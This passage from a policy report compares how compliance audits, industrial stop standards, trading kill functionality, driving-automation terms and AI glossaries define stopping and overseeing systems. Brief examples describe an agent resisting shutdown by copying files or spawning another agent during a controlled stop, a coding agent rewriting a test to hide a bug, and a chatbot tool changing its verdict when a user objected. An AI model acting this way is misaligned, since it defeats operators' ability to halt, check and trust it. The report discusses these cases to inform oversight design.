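### Legal experts and online checkers

People trained in law also disagree about compliance. For *AIReg-Bench*, Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2025) had a language model write 120 extracts from the technical documentation of fictional high-risk AI systems. Three legal experts then scored each extract from 1 to 5 on how likely the system was to comply with one article of the EU AI Act. The five articles used included Article 14, which contains the stop-button requirement.

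Agreement among the three raters was 0.651, measured with Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic similar to kappa that also works with more than two raters and with scales. Marino and colleagues consider this level of agreement moderate and too low to support strong conclusions. The raters gave one credit-scoring system scores of 1, 5 and 5.

They suggest that the Act's newness may be partly responsible, since courts have not interpreted it and the technical standards that should spell out its duties are unfinished. But some of the disagreement seems to have little to do with wording. One of the six experts tended to give much lower scores than the others and another tended to give higher ones. Without those two, the agreement rises to 0.786. A definition might bring them closer if they understood the articles differently, but it would help much less if they only differed in how strictly they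 judged thin documentation. The experts also disagreed most about the articles on data governance and on accuracy and cybersecurity, so vague language about stopping an AI system can't explain most of the problem.

The experts were law students, graduates and lawyers reading short texts, whereas a real auditor could have asked the company a question or pressed the button.

Article 14 requires more than a stop button, which makes compliance harder to audit. For instance, the people who oversee a system should understand its capacities and limitations and interpret its output correctly. An auditor can easily check that a stop button exists, but it is much harder to check that the person next to it would recognise a bad refund. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) considers turning the article into a checklist for auditors, but suggests that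 an exhaustive one would be difficult to write.

Some companies will consult a free online tool before they hire an auditor. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman and colleagues, 2026) examined twelve such tools, which ask about an AI system and report which duties apply. Only four or five of the twelve covered human oversight. The researchers also ran the same six invented scenarios through eight questionnaire-based tools. All eight gave a risk level, but only four stated the user's role, such as provider or deployer, and only two stated what kind of thing they had assessed, such as a model or a system.

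These omissions could lead an auditor to test the wrong thing. If the shop's report doesn't distinguish the model from the refund agent built around it, the shop may ask an auditor to check that the model provider can halt inference. The refund agent would pass that test even though the script would keep paying refunds. One of the chatbot-based tools was also unreliable, changing its classification of a system from prohibited to high-risk when the user objected.

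### New York's audits of hiring software

In July 2023 New York City became the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring algorithms. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, Local Law 144. According to the department's page *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, an employer may not use such a tool unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year, information about the audit is public, and candidates have received certain notices.

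Whether a tool needs an audit depends on a definition. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that the law covers software that employers use to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". Under the department's rules, software does this if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's.

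Suppose two employers buy the same program that scores applicants. One gives the score more weight than anything else, and the other gives it the same weight as the interview. Only the first employer needs an audit, although the program may treat applicants identically at both companies. An auditor couldn't tell from the software alone whether the law applies, because that depends on how the employer describes its own hiring process.

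*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) reports that 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023, a few months after enforcement began, and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The researchers then followed up with the employers. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One employer had published an audit with a long explanation of why the law didn't cover its tool.

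The researchers could not conclude that the other employers were breaking the law. An employer without a published audit might use no hiring software, might have decided that its software fell outside the definition, or might have had an audit and not published it. The researchers called this "null compliance", meaning that an outsider can't tell whether a missing report is a violation.

Employers also had a reason not to publish their audits, so the definition explains only part of this. The law doesn't forbid biased tools, but a published audit with a bad result could help someone sue for discrimination. In a companion study, several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it. Those clients knew the law applied. A clearer definition would have removed an excuse for other employers, but these clients would still have had a motive to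 hide the report.

The results of the published audits can also depend on how the auditor defines the applicant pool. The audits report an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group selected most often. American employers commonly treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a warehouse job, and the software selects 50 men and 30 women. For an office job with the same numbers of applicants, it selects 30 men and 50 women. The ratio is 0.6 for each job. If the auditor pools the two jobs, the software has selected 80 men and 80 women, and the ratio is 1.0.

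*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) points out that the city's guidance doesn't address this difference between pooled ratios and ratios for each position, and recommends measuring by position, as existing employment standards do. Wright and colleagues found 386 ratios in published audits, of which only nine were below 0.8. They suspect that employers withheld unfavourable results, though pooling could also have hidden some problems.

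The rules leave other decisions to the auditor too. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, a 2024 discussion of AI auditing, lists among them how the auditor gets access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Two auditors who agreed on every definition could still reach different results if one saw the software's raw scores and the other saw only a spreadsheet from the vendor.

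### What the State Comptroller found

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of how the city had enforced the law up to June that year. The department had found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations in the same audits.

This probably isn't a case of two readers applying different definitions, although it looks like one. Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the 32 companies came from lists of employers that had already published audits, which means few of them can have been disputing whether the law applied. The potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the way companies had posted the results. Different readings of the rules may have played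 some part. However, the Comptroller criticised the department for not consulting the city's technology office and not using its own enforcement workbook, and a shared definition would not have made staff use the workbook.

The department relied mostly on complaints, but these often failed to reach it. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's information line to report problems with hiring software, operators sent 75% of the calls to the wrong place.

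The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It accepted ten of the thirteen recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to investigate all 17 potential violations. Nobody has therefore established how many were real, or whether the department or the Comptroller read the audits more accurately.

A separate review of city agencies' own use of AI suggests that progress on definitions doesn't guarantee good oversight. According to City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026), the Comptroller found that the city had made progress on defining AI since 2023 but still had no complete inventory of its AI tools and relied on agencies to report what they used. An auditor can't test a tool missing from the inventory, however well the city defines AI.

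### Testing whether a definition helps

We can't tell from New York's experience how much a better definition would have improved the audits, because weak enforcement, limited access and the employers' own interests also affected the results. Perez's preparation for his incident study is closer to a direct test.

Before classifying the 1,400 incidents, he ran three pilots in which two coders worked without seeing each other's answers. Each pilot exposed a boundary on which they disagreed, and he wrote a rule to settle it. Their agreement on what had stopped the system, measured by kappa, rose from 0.23 to 0.56 and then to 0.77. The last figure came from new incidents that had not been used to write the rules, so the coders could not simply have been learning the right answers to familiar cases.

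This is encouraging, but kappa was only 0.46 on the full set of incidents. Perez set aside just 80 incidents for developing and checking the rules, so the pilot figures rest on small samples, and the later incidents may have raised questions that the pilots missed. No comparison group worked with the old rules, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement came from better definitions and how much from an easier set of incidents.

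A proper experiment would not be difficult to design. Researchers could build forty test systems like the refund agent, with different faults in the way they stop. Two groups of auditors would get the same logs, access and time. One group would work from the catalogue's phrase about immediately halting AI agent activity, and the other from a version that defined each word. The researchers could then calculate kappa within each group and compare the two values.

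They would also have to compare the auditors' findings with what each system did after the stop, because a high kappa would not show that the findings were right.

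## How machinery, trading and driving automation fixed their terms

Some older industries already have definitions precise enough for an experiment like that. Machine builders classify stops by what happens to the power, European financial regulators specify which orders a trading firm must be able to cancel, and automotive engineers have a term for the condition in which a failed driverless car should come to rest. All three definitions are more precise than "halt", although none has prevented every failure it was meant to address.

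### Three ways to stop a machine

IEC 60204-1, the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard on the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop. They differ in what happens to the power supply of the actuators, which are the motors and other parts that make a machine move. ISO 13850, the International Organization for Standardization's standard on emergency stops, allows only categories 0 and 1.

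| Category | What happens | Allowed as an emergency stop |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The power goes off at once, and the machine comes to rest however it can | Yes |
| 1 | The machine brakes under power, and then the power goes off | Yes |
| 2 | The machine stops under power, and the power stays on | No |

The electrical equipment maker Schneider Electric describes category 0 as an uncontrolled stop and category 1 as a controlled one. *Stop Category*, a glossary entry from the sensor maker wenglor, limits category 2 to changes of operating mode, probably because a machine with its power still on could start moving again while somebody has a hand inside it.

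Cutting the power at once isn't always the safest choice, because a motor without power can't brake. If a heavy saw blade took a minute to coast to a stop but its motor could brake it in three seconds, a category 0 stop would leave the blade turning for another 57 seconds. A crane that lifts steel with an electromagnet would drop its load. *Stop Categories*, an article on choosing between the three, quotes a note in the IEC standard that an uncontrolled stop does not imply any particular state of the mechanical or hydraulic brakes. The designer of a machine with a raised arm therefore has to provide for those brakes separately. Sudden stops can also hurt people directly. Perez notes that pressing an escalator's stop button without cause can injure the riders.

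The designer chooses between categories 0 and 1 after a risk assessment. Even category 1 can be interpreted in different ways. Schneider Electric says the power goes off once the machine has stopped, whereas wenglor describes a time delay. SEW-EURODRIVE's *Notes on the stop categories according to EN 60204-1* matches category 1 to a function that cuts the power after a set time. If the brakes were worn, that function could cut the power while the machine was still moving.

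Engineers also distinguish an emergency stop from "emergency switching off". *Emergency stop*, by the safety equipment maker Pilz, explains that an emergency stop halts a dangerous movement and need not cut power to the whole machine, while emergency switching off removes all power from the system. A worker who is getting an electric shock needs emergency switching off.

Neither standard binds anyone by itself. The legal duty to fit an emergency stop comes from the EU's Machinery Directive of 2006, whose preamble gives legal certainty as a reason for defining concepts as precisely as possible. BSI's *BS EN ISO 13850* (2008), the British edition of the standard, shows how the standard relates to the directive. The European Commission asked the standards body CEN for a standard that would give manufacturers a way to meet the legal requirements. Once the Commission cites such a standard in the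 EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a machine built to it meets the requirements it covers. A manufacturer can use another design, but must then prove that it is safe enough.

NIST's *A Guide to the EU Machinery Directive*, written for an earlier version of the law, lists testable properties of a stop button. The stop command must stay in force until someone deliberately releases it, and releasing it must not restart the machine. Where machines work together, the button must also stop upstream and downstream equipment if leaving it running could be dangerous. An inspector can press the button under full load, time the stop, check whether the conveyor feeding the machine has also stopped, and then release the button to see whether the machine restarts.

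These rules can't make anyone press the button, as the escalator accident near Boston showed. Machine builders also don't rely on the emergency stop as their main protection. Motor Control Warehouse's *Implementing Emergency Stop Systems* describes it as a "complementary protective measure", a backup for guards and safer design. ISO 13850 doesn't apply to machines where an emergency stop would not lessen the risk (ISO, 2006).

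### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Trading firms need a way to stop their software because it can lose money faster than people can find the fault. The standard example is Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) describes what happened there on 1 August 2012.

Knight had updated its order router, the program that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. A technician copied the new code to only seven of the router's eight servers. The new code reused a setting that, on the eighth server, still switched on a function Knight had abandoned in 2003. That function could no longer detect when it had filled an order, because Knight had moved the part that counted the shares and had not retested the rest.

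So the eighth server kept sending orders. The router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up with unwanted positions worth billions of dollars and lost over $460 million on them.

Knight had no procedure for halting the router. Its technology staff looked for the fault while the router kept trading, and they removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly, which activated the abandoned function there too. Before the market opened, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned this function, but Knight had not designed the emails as alerts and nobody acted on them. The SEC concluded that the staff had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market.

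A rule requiring brokers to control such risks had already been in force for a year, and Knight's trouble was partly about wording. Employees disagreed about whether some of its written procedures required them to evaluate a control or only to confirm that it existed. The chief executive was supposed to certify that the controls complied with the rule, but he signed a document certifying that Knight had "processes" to comply. He hadn't noticed the difference, but the SEC still treated it as a violation. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million settlement, its first enforcement action under the rule.

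### What a trading firm must be able to cancel

EU law defines at least part of what Knight lacked, under the name "kill functionality". The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires a firm that trades by algorithm to be able, as an emergency measure, to cancel immediately "any or all of its unexecuted orders" at one trading venue or at every venue it uses. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, drafted the text after public consultations, and the Commission adopted it as a regulation, which binds firms directly.

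The definition specifies which orders the firm has to cancel, including those from individual traders, trading desks and clients. The firm must also be able to identify which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order, so that it can cancel one faulty algorithm's orders and leave the rest. Compliance staff without access to the kill functionality must at all times be able to reach someone who has it.

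Software suppliers could build to the EU rule fairly directly. CQG's *Emergency Controls*, a page in a trading program's manual, describes a screen made for the rule that lets users cancel waiting orders by customer, account, trader or algorithm.

One question firms still had was whether they had to connect all their systems to a single button. ESMA answered in *Kill functionality* (2017) that they did not, and that a firm could use a combination of switches and procedures. But a single decision by the firm has to be enough to immediately withdraw all its orders, or any subset of them. This test is useful because it doesn't depend on how the firm has built its systems.

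Cancelling orders is different from switching off the algorithm that sends them, and the regulation covers switching off in a separate article on testing. Knight would have needed both, because kill functionality alone would have removed the orders waiting at that moment and the router would have sent more. Neither measure would have reversed the 4 million trades.

Each year the firm must assess its own compliance and write a validation report, which senior management must approve. It must also test whether its systems and emergency controls can cope with twice the highest volume of messages and trades from the previous six months. A faulty algorithm may well flood the same systems that staff need to cancel its orders. The weak points are that the firm assesses itself and that "immediately" has no set time limit.

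Exchanges have their own kill functionality, so cancelling orders doesn't depend entirely on the firm whose software has failed. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires a trading venue to be able to cancel a member's unexecuted orders at the member's request if the member can't delete them itself, when the order book contains erroneous duplicates, or after a suspension.

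Britain kept the EU's rules on algorithmic trading after Brexit, but they did not prevent an expensive mistake at Citigroup's London business on 2 May 2022. A trader who meant to sell $58 million of shares created an order for $444 billion. The firm's controls blocked $255 billion of it, according to the FCA, one of the two British regulators that fined the firm. The rest went to a trading algorithm. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) reports that the trader cancelled the order about 15 minutes after entering it. Cancelling prevented a much larger sale, but it depended on the trader noticing the error, and by then the algorithm had sold $1.4 billion of shares.

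The trader had seen a pop-up window with 711 alerts about the order, but it showed only 18 at a time, and the trader could override most of them without reading them all. The regulator also found that the firm had tested its systems one by one but had never followed an order through all of them. An auditor who tested only an AI agent's stop button could make the same mistake.

Prices in Nordic markets crashed the same day, which led European regulators to review firms' controls. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) now distinguishes a "hard block", which a trader can't override, from a "soft block", a warning the trader can dismiss. A limit that the trading desk can lift by itself doesn't count as hard, whatever the firm calls it. Suppliers of AI guardrails could use the same distinction.

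The briefing also describes a gap in the 2017 regulation, which requires firms to test every "algorithmic trading strategy" without defining "strategy". Some firms could count many instruments and venues as one strategy, and others could claim to have thousands, so the amount of testing depended on how each firm counted. ESMA has now proposed non-binding definitions of "strategy" and "algorithm", almost nine years after the regulation, which had defined kill functionality from the start.

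### Where a driverless car should come to rest

SAE International, an association of engineers, first published J3016, its vocabulary for driving automation, in 2014. The current edition, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), was written jointly with ISO. It sorts driving features into six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation), according to the roles of the driver and the system. At Level 2, the car steers, brakes and accelerates, but the driver must supervise it constantly. At Level 3, the system does all the driving under certain conditions, and a person must take over when prompted. A Level 4 system must be able to handle its own failures.

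When a trip cannot or should not continue, the automated driving system brings the car to a "minimal risk condition", which J3016 defines as "a stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash. The car might pull onto the shoulder, switch on its hazard lights and call for help. It might also stop in its lane or drive back to the depot, depending on what has failed and where.

J3016 is voluntary and expressly imposes no requirements. It has legal effect only where a legislature or regulator adopts its terms, as California did in its rules for testing driverless vehicles. The manufacturer assigns a feature's automation level according to what it designed the feature to do, and SAE International accepts that no practical set of tests could verify the level conclusively. Under J3016, someone who falls asleep while using a Level 3 feature is still responsible for taking over. That definition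 helps a court decide after a crash whose job it was to take over, more than it helps other people on the road.

The definition of "minimal risk condition" has needed revision. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019) quotes an earlier edition's definition, which had only "a condition", without "stable" or "stopped". The consortium, an industry group, set out to specify what a car should do in particular road and vehicle conditions.

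An essay published by the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) raised a more serious objection. If the minimal risk condition is whatever the automated system can manage in the circumstances, every system that can stop achieves it. A car that always stops dead in its lane would qualify as Level 4, and Level 3 would no longer be a separate category.

The essay proposes two terms instead. The *attainable* condition is the best that the system can do in its present state. The *expected* condition is the best that a working system could do with the same vehicle on the same road. If the driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, no system could reach the shoulder, so stopping in the lane is both attainable and expected. But if a collision with a deer destroys the sensors, the system may only be able to stop in the lane, while the expected condition is still stopping on the shoulder, so the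 system has failed even if it reaches the attainable condition. The essay acknowledges that engineers would have to decide which parts belong to the automated system and which to the rest of the car, which is difficult for parts like a brake actuator that could be either.

J3016 advises against the terms "self-driving" and "autonomous" because people use them for very different things, and it discourages using "control" without qualification. But it has no power over advertising, so a carmaker can still sell a Level 2 feature under a name like "Autopilot" that doesn't tell drivers they have to supervise it.

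People have also invented their own levels. In a 2021 interview with SAE's magazine, Autonomous Vehicle Engineering, one of the people behind J3016 insisted that there was no such thing as "Level 2-Plus". The interviewee also defended the standard as a convention that could have been different, but said that critics would have had no language for their arguments without it. That defence seems fair, because a vocabulary can be useful to engineers and lawyers for years even if it doesn't change what salespeople call the product.

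### What an AI agent has in common with them

The stop categories apply quite well to AI agents. A category 0 stop would cut an agent's access to the model and every tool at once. If the agent was moving a database, this could leave two incomplete copies, much as a power cut leaves the saw blade spinning. In a category 1 stop, the agent would finish or reverse its current step within a time limit and then lose access. A category 2 stop would pause the agent but leave all its passwords valid, and the ISO rule against using that category in an emergency seems right for agents too.

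An agent that resists shutdown might use the time allowed for a controlled stop to copy files or start another agent, which a saw can't do in its three seconds of braking. An operator who no longer trusts the agent should therefore accept the damage of a category 0 stop. A machine's designer can choose the stop category in advance, but an agent's operator may need both categories and a rule for choosing between them.

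Ownership is a bigger obstacle. A factory owner can wire the conveyor to the same emergency button as the saw because both belong to the factory, and can tell when the saw has stopped. Perez contrasts the simple stop of an escalator with the sequenced shutdown of a process plant, the networked stop of a railway, and the distributed stop that agents require, where many parties hold control and the activity may continue elsewhere. The equipment "upstream and downstream" of an agent may be another company's model and a third company's payment service.

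Trading is the closest match, because a trading firm also sends instructions at high speed to systems it doesn't own. The online shop with the refund agent could borrow the wording almost unchanged. It would have to be able to immediately cancel any or all refunds that the agent has approved but the payment service has not yet executed. Six refunds went out after the supervisor pressed the shop's stop button, so the button would fail this test whether or not the script that sent them counts as AI.

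Under ESMA's guidance on outsourcing, a firm that uses another company's algorithm should be able to suspend it unconditionally, without the supplier's consent. A business that configures agents on someone else's platform could ask for the same right in its contract.

This works in trading because every exchange accepts a message that cancels an order, and regulators supervise both exchanges and trading firms. Email has no equivalent message. The trading definition deliberately covers only unexecuted orders, so a firm in Knight's position would still own billions of dollars of shares it never wanted. A similar definition for AI agents would not cover payments they had already completed.

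The Stanford essay's distinction may be the most useful lesson from driving, because the EU AI Act leaves "safe state" undefined. If a safe state is whatever the supplier's product can reach, every product will pass. The shop could instead use the safe-state test from its audit as the expected state. A product that left refunds in the queue would then have failed, even if it had shut down as its designers intended.

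That definition would suit only the shop, however. A car with broken sensors is nearly always safer stopped on the shoulder than driving. But an agent that passes alarms from patient monitors to nurses may be most dangerous when it stops, so its safe state would have to include somebody else watching the monitors. A general standard could require each deployer to define the safe state for its own use, but it probably couldn't supply one definition for all.

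## What existing AI glossaries define and leave out

A general standard might not be able to define a safe state for every deployer, but readers could at least expect it to define "kill switch". Standards bodies, governments, scientists and professional associations have published several AI vocabularies since 2022. These cover hundreds of terms, from "genetic algorithm" to "deep fake", but the easiest to consult contain almost nothing about stopping or limiting a system.

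### Six vocabularies and their authority

The main vocabulary among technical standards is ISO/IEC 22989, *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022). A joint committee of ISO and IEC prepared it, partly for people drafting other standards. CEN adopted the text unchanged in June 2023. Under the European edition, the national standards organisations of 34 countries, including Britain and Türkiye, must also adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards, but companies can still use other terms. The British Standards Institution's catalogue lists the 2022 edition as current but under review.

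Article 3 of the EU AI Act is the only one of the six lists with legal force, and changing one of its definitions generally requires new legislation.

*The Language of Trustworthy AI* (Atherton, Schwartz and colleagues, 2023) presents NIST's glossary as a way to show readers the various meanings of a term without declaring one of them correct. The glossary contains 511 terms and allows up to five definitions for each; 218 terms have at least two. Its compilers preferred standards and peer-reviewed work, but also used journalism, dictionaries and websites. When they found no written definition of a term, they sometimes used the definition of a similar one. The glossary therefore records how terms are used, and a company can't meaningfully comply with it. NIST still offers it as a beta spreadsheet on its *Glossary* page and promises a final version later.

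Officials and outside experts working under the EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council, a forum for the two governments, wrote the *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence*. For the first edition, in May 2023, they compared existing European and American definitions of 65 terms and wrote an agreed version of each. They left out any terms that legislators on either side were still defining. This avoided interfering with the legislators, but it also excluded the terms for which an agreed definition might have mattered most.

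The working group then asked for comments and received 34 contributions. The second edition, which came out in April 2024, as Nextgov's *US, EU update shared AI taxonomy, unveil new research alliance* (2024) reported, added 13 terms and amended 24. Nobody had commented on 24 of the original 65 terms, which the group took as evidence of an emerging consensus. It could equally mean that the commenters had no interest in those terms. Neither government has to use the list, and the first edition expressly did not aim for complete harmonisation.

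The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence on general-purpose AI and was published by the British government. Its glossary, written by scientists, explains how the report uses its terms and has no legal force. The first edition came out in 2025, so the authors have been able to revise their terms fairly quickly.

The last list belongs to the IAPP, a professional association best known for its work on privacy. A research fellow compiled 61 key AI governance terms in 2023, and the association has since expanded the list to more than 100. Its staff align the definitions with laws and official frameworks, and try to cover the concepts in the association's own training and certification. IAPP's *Update to Key Terms for AI Governance* explains some earlier additions, such as "compute", which the association added because access to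 computing power was becoming an important policy problem. Nobody has to use these definitions either, but people studying for the certificate have a good reason to learn them, so the list may influence company compliance departments more than its legal status suggests.

### What the lists contain

The table shows which of the lists define the four terms and their near-synonyms. "Not checked" marks text that remains unverified.

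| Vocabulary | Kill switch, circuit breaker, escalation | Guardrail | Safeguard | Shutdown, override | Human oversight | Nearest entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 22989, general AI terms | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing | Autonomy, heteronomy |
| ISO/IEC 22989, trustworthiness terms | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
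| NIST glossary | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| EU AI Act, Article 3 | Not checked | Missing | Missing | Not checked | Not checked | Recall |
| International AI Safety Report 2026 | Missing | Missing | Defined | Missing | Missing | Control, human in the loop |
| IAPP key terms | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Fail-safe plans |
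| EU-US list | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing | Autonomy |

The one definition in the table is broad. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines a safeguard as "a protective measure intended to prevent an AI system from causing harm". A software filter, a trained refusal, a stop button and a locked server room would all qualify. A filter that never worked would also qualify if it was intended to prevent harm. This definition is adequate for a scientific review, but an auditor would still need to know what the safeguard was supposed to do.

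The same glossary's closest entry to "kill switch" is "control", which it defines as the ability to influence a system's behaviour in a desired way, including by halting it. The entry doesn't specify which part of the system has to halt. Auditors use "control" differently, to mean a particular measure that they test rather than an ability.

ISO/IEC 22989 uses the term "heteronomy" for a system that operates under the constraint of external intervention, control or oversight. The term presumably covers both an agent with a working kill switch and one whose owner can only restrict its spending. The standard's section on "AI controllability" is the most likely place to find more specific terms.

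The Safety Report's glossary defines "human in the loop", meaning that people review and approve actions before a system carries them out, but has no entry for "human oversight". The Singapore Consensus describes human oversight more broadly, including approval in advance, monitoring while the agent works, reviewing decisions in batches, and oversight with the help of another AI system. If the online shop's staff checked the day's refunds every evening, that could count as human oversight in the Consensus's sense, provided the refunds were small and easy to recover. It would not put a human in the loop, because the agent would already have paid the refunds.

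The gaps may exist partly because compilers usually start from existing documents. The EU-US group gave special attention to proposals with authoritative references, and NIST's compilers looked first in standards and official reports. But the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) does not define "shut down", and the EU AI Act does not define "safe state". Compilers who wait for lawmakers to define such terms will have no definitions to use if lawmakers assume that experts have already defined them.

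### Where the definitions conflict

Even if a glossary defined "kill switch", the definition would probably depend on words such as "model", "inference" and "autonomous", whose definitions differ across existing glossaries.

| Term | One definition | A conflicting definition |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | ISO/IEC 22989: able to change its own intended use or goal without outside intervention, control or oversight | EU-US list: a level of independence from human involvement |
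| Model | ISO/IEC 22989: a physical, mathematical or logical representation of something | Safety Report: a computer program that processes inputs to perform tasks |
| Inference | ISO/IEC 22989: reasoning from premises, which may be facts or rules | Safety Report: producing outputs by applying what the AI learnt in training |
| Loss-of-control scenario | Safety Report: AI operates outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it | H.R. 9917: AI pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend |
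| Systemic risk | Safety Report: risk from changes in behaviour, organisations or society, rather than directly from AI capabilities | EU AI Act: risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models |

The conflicting definitions of "autonomy" could cause a contract dispute. Suppose a bank's contract requires human approval for "all autonomous actions", and the supplier's agent pays invoices without asking anyone but can't change its own goal. Under the EU-US definition, the agent has a fairly high level of autonomy, so the bank should be approving its payments. Under ISO/IEC 22989, the agent is only automated, because the standard uses "automation" for a system that functions without human intervention under specified conditions. The supplier could therefore argue that the agent takes no autonomous actions.

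The EU-US group also changed its definition of an autonomous system. The first edition of its list defined it as a system that could respond to situations nobody had programmed or anticipated. The second edition kept that idea but put the system's independence from people first. A contract that cites the list should therefore specify the edition.

The definition of "inference" matters because H.R. 9917 would require companies to be able to stop it. A fraud check that applies fixed rules to each payment would count as inference under ISO/IEC 22989's definition but not the Safety Report's, because its rules were not learnt through training. The definition of "model" causes a similar problem. An operator can end a running program, but a model defined as a representation does not run, so a literal reader might think a clause about shutting a model down required the company to delete the file.

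The broad definition of a loss-of-control scenario in H.R. 9917 would cover a coding agent that rewrites a test to hide a bug. The same case would fall outside the Safety Report's definition because the customer can close the program.

The Safety Report notes in its entry for "systemic risk" that the EU AI Act defines the term differently. This is the only conflict between definitions that a glossary entry points out. A company that missed the note might focus on over-reliance and job losses when the Act's definition concerns dangerous model capabilities.

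"Agent" has several definitions. ISO/IEC 22989 describes an AI agent as an automated entity that senses and responds to its environment and acts to achieve its goals, which might cover a thermostat. The US defence department's AI office, the CDAO, lists three meanings and states the context for each. In general AI writing, an agent is a program acting for a person or organisation. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and reward, it is the model that learns. For language models, it is a program that relies on the model to plan and carry out complex tasks with external tools. Listing each meaning with its context seems better, because specialists already use the word differently and readers can tell which meaning applies.

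### Defining AI to build it, study it or regulate it

Some of these conflicts arise because people write definitions for different purposes. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a review from the Institute for Law and AI, collects 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI. It groups the terms by what they emphasise: the form the AI takes, how researchers might develop it, its effects on society, or particular dangerous capabilities. The review does not cover terms for stopping AI, but its account of why people define terms applies to them too.

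Definitions of AI serve three purposes. The first is technological. Researchers who want to build AI use definitions to settle what belongs to their field and what they are trying to make. The second is sociotechnical, for studying how AI affects the world around it. The third is regulatory, and requires a definition that lawmakers and regulators can apply in practice.

A definition of "kill switch" could serve several purposes. KILLBENCH requires the switch to act before any harmful action completes, which is useful to researchers comparing designs. To study incidents, Perez needed rules for deciding whether somebody had stopped a system, whatever device they had used. A legislator needs to identify who must be able to stop what, and an engineer's definition may leave out who has that responsibility.

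The choice of definition also affects how people see a problem. Krafft and colleagues, cited in the review, found that AI researchers tended to define AI by its technical functions, whereas policymakers more often compared it with human performance. They suggest that this comparison may draw policymakers' attention towards future threats. Other research in the review found that the definition of "AI research" changes which measures people use to decide which country is ahead.

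For laws, the review warns of "governance misspecification", which occurs when lawmakers use a term as a stand-in for what they care about and the two don't match, or no longer match. One of its examples is the computing threshold in the 1990s export controls. A requirement for a stop button could fail in the same way, since a button like the refund agent's can work as designed without preventing the harm lawmakers care about.

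The review does not choose one definition for each term, because different definitions may suit different users. That is reasonable for a literature review, but a contract has only two parties and usually one purpose, so its drafters have less excuse for leaving the choice open.

### The OECD's crosswalk

A company that has to follow several frameworks may care more about whether two terms require the same work than about which definition is best. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, addresses this in its 2026 *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*. The glossary has only eight entries, but each explains how the OECD uses a term, how other frameworks use it, how those uses differ, and which meaning applies in the guidance.

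Companies begin by working out where an AI system might cause harm. Different OECD documents call this step "define" or "identify", NIST calls it "map", and the risk-management standard ISO 31000 calls it "scope". The OECD concludes that these are broadly the same actions and uses "define" for all of them. A company that has done NIST's mapping can therefore reuse much of the work.

The entry on risk shows that the OECD and NIST define the term differently. In the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies, risk means the likelihood of harm to people, the environment or society, including harm connected with a firm's business partners. NIST's definition covers both good and bad consequences. The chance that the refund agent will cost the shop money is clearly a risk under NIST's definition, but not obviously one under the OECD's. The OECD would be more concerned about customers wrongly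 losing their refunds. If the shop copied its NIST risk list into an OECD report, it could leave out the people the OECD wants it to consider.

The same entry distinguishes an AI incident, which leads to harm, from an AI hazard, which could plausibly do so. OpenAI's agents created at least a hazard when they first reached the internet in July 2026, even before they damaged anything. A company could use the distinction to decide when staff must escalate a problem.

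The crosswalk sometimes makes the frameworks look more alike than they are. The OECD uses "treat" to mean ceasing, preventing or mitigating a risk, and considers NIST's "manage" generally consistent with this, though it notes that NIST also allows a company to transfer or accept a risk. A shop that insured itself against an agent's bad refunds without changing the agent might be managing the risk in NIST's sense, but would hardly be treating it in the OECD's sense.

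None of the eight entries covers a kill switch, guardrail, circuit breaker or escalation, though "ceasing" a risk could involve stopping a system. The OECD usually adopts the broadest meaning of a term, which would also work badly for a stop. If "halt" included ending inference, revoking tool access and shutting down every worker, the shop would need to know whether it had to do all three or could choose one.

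### Copied definitions and commercial lists

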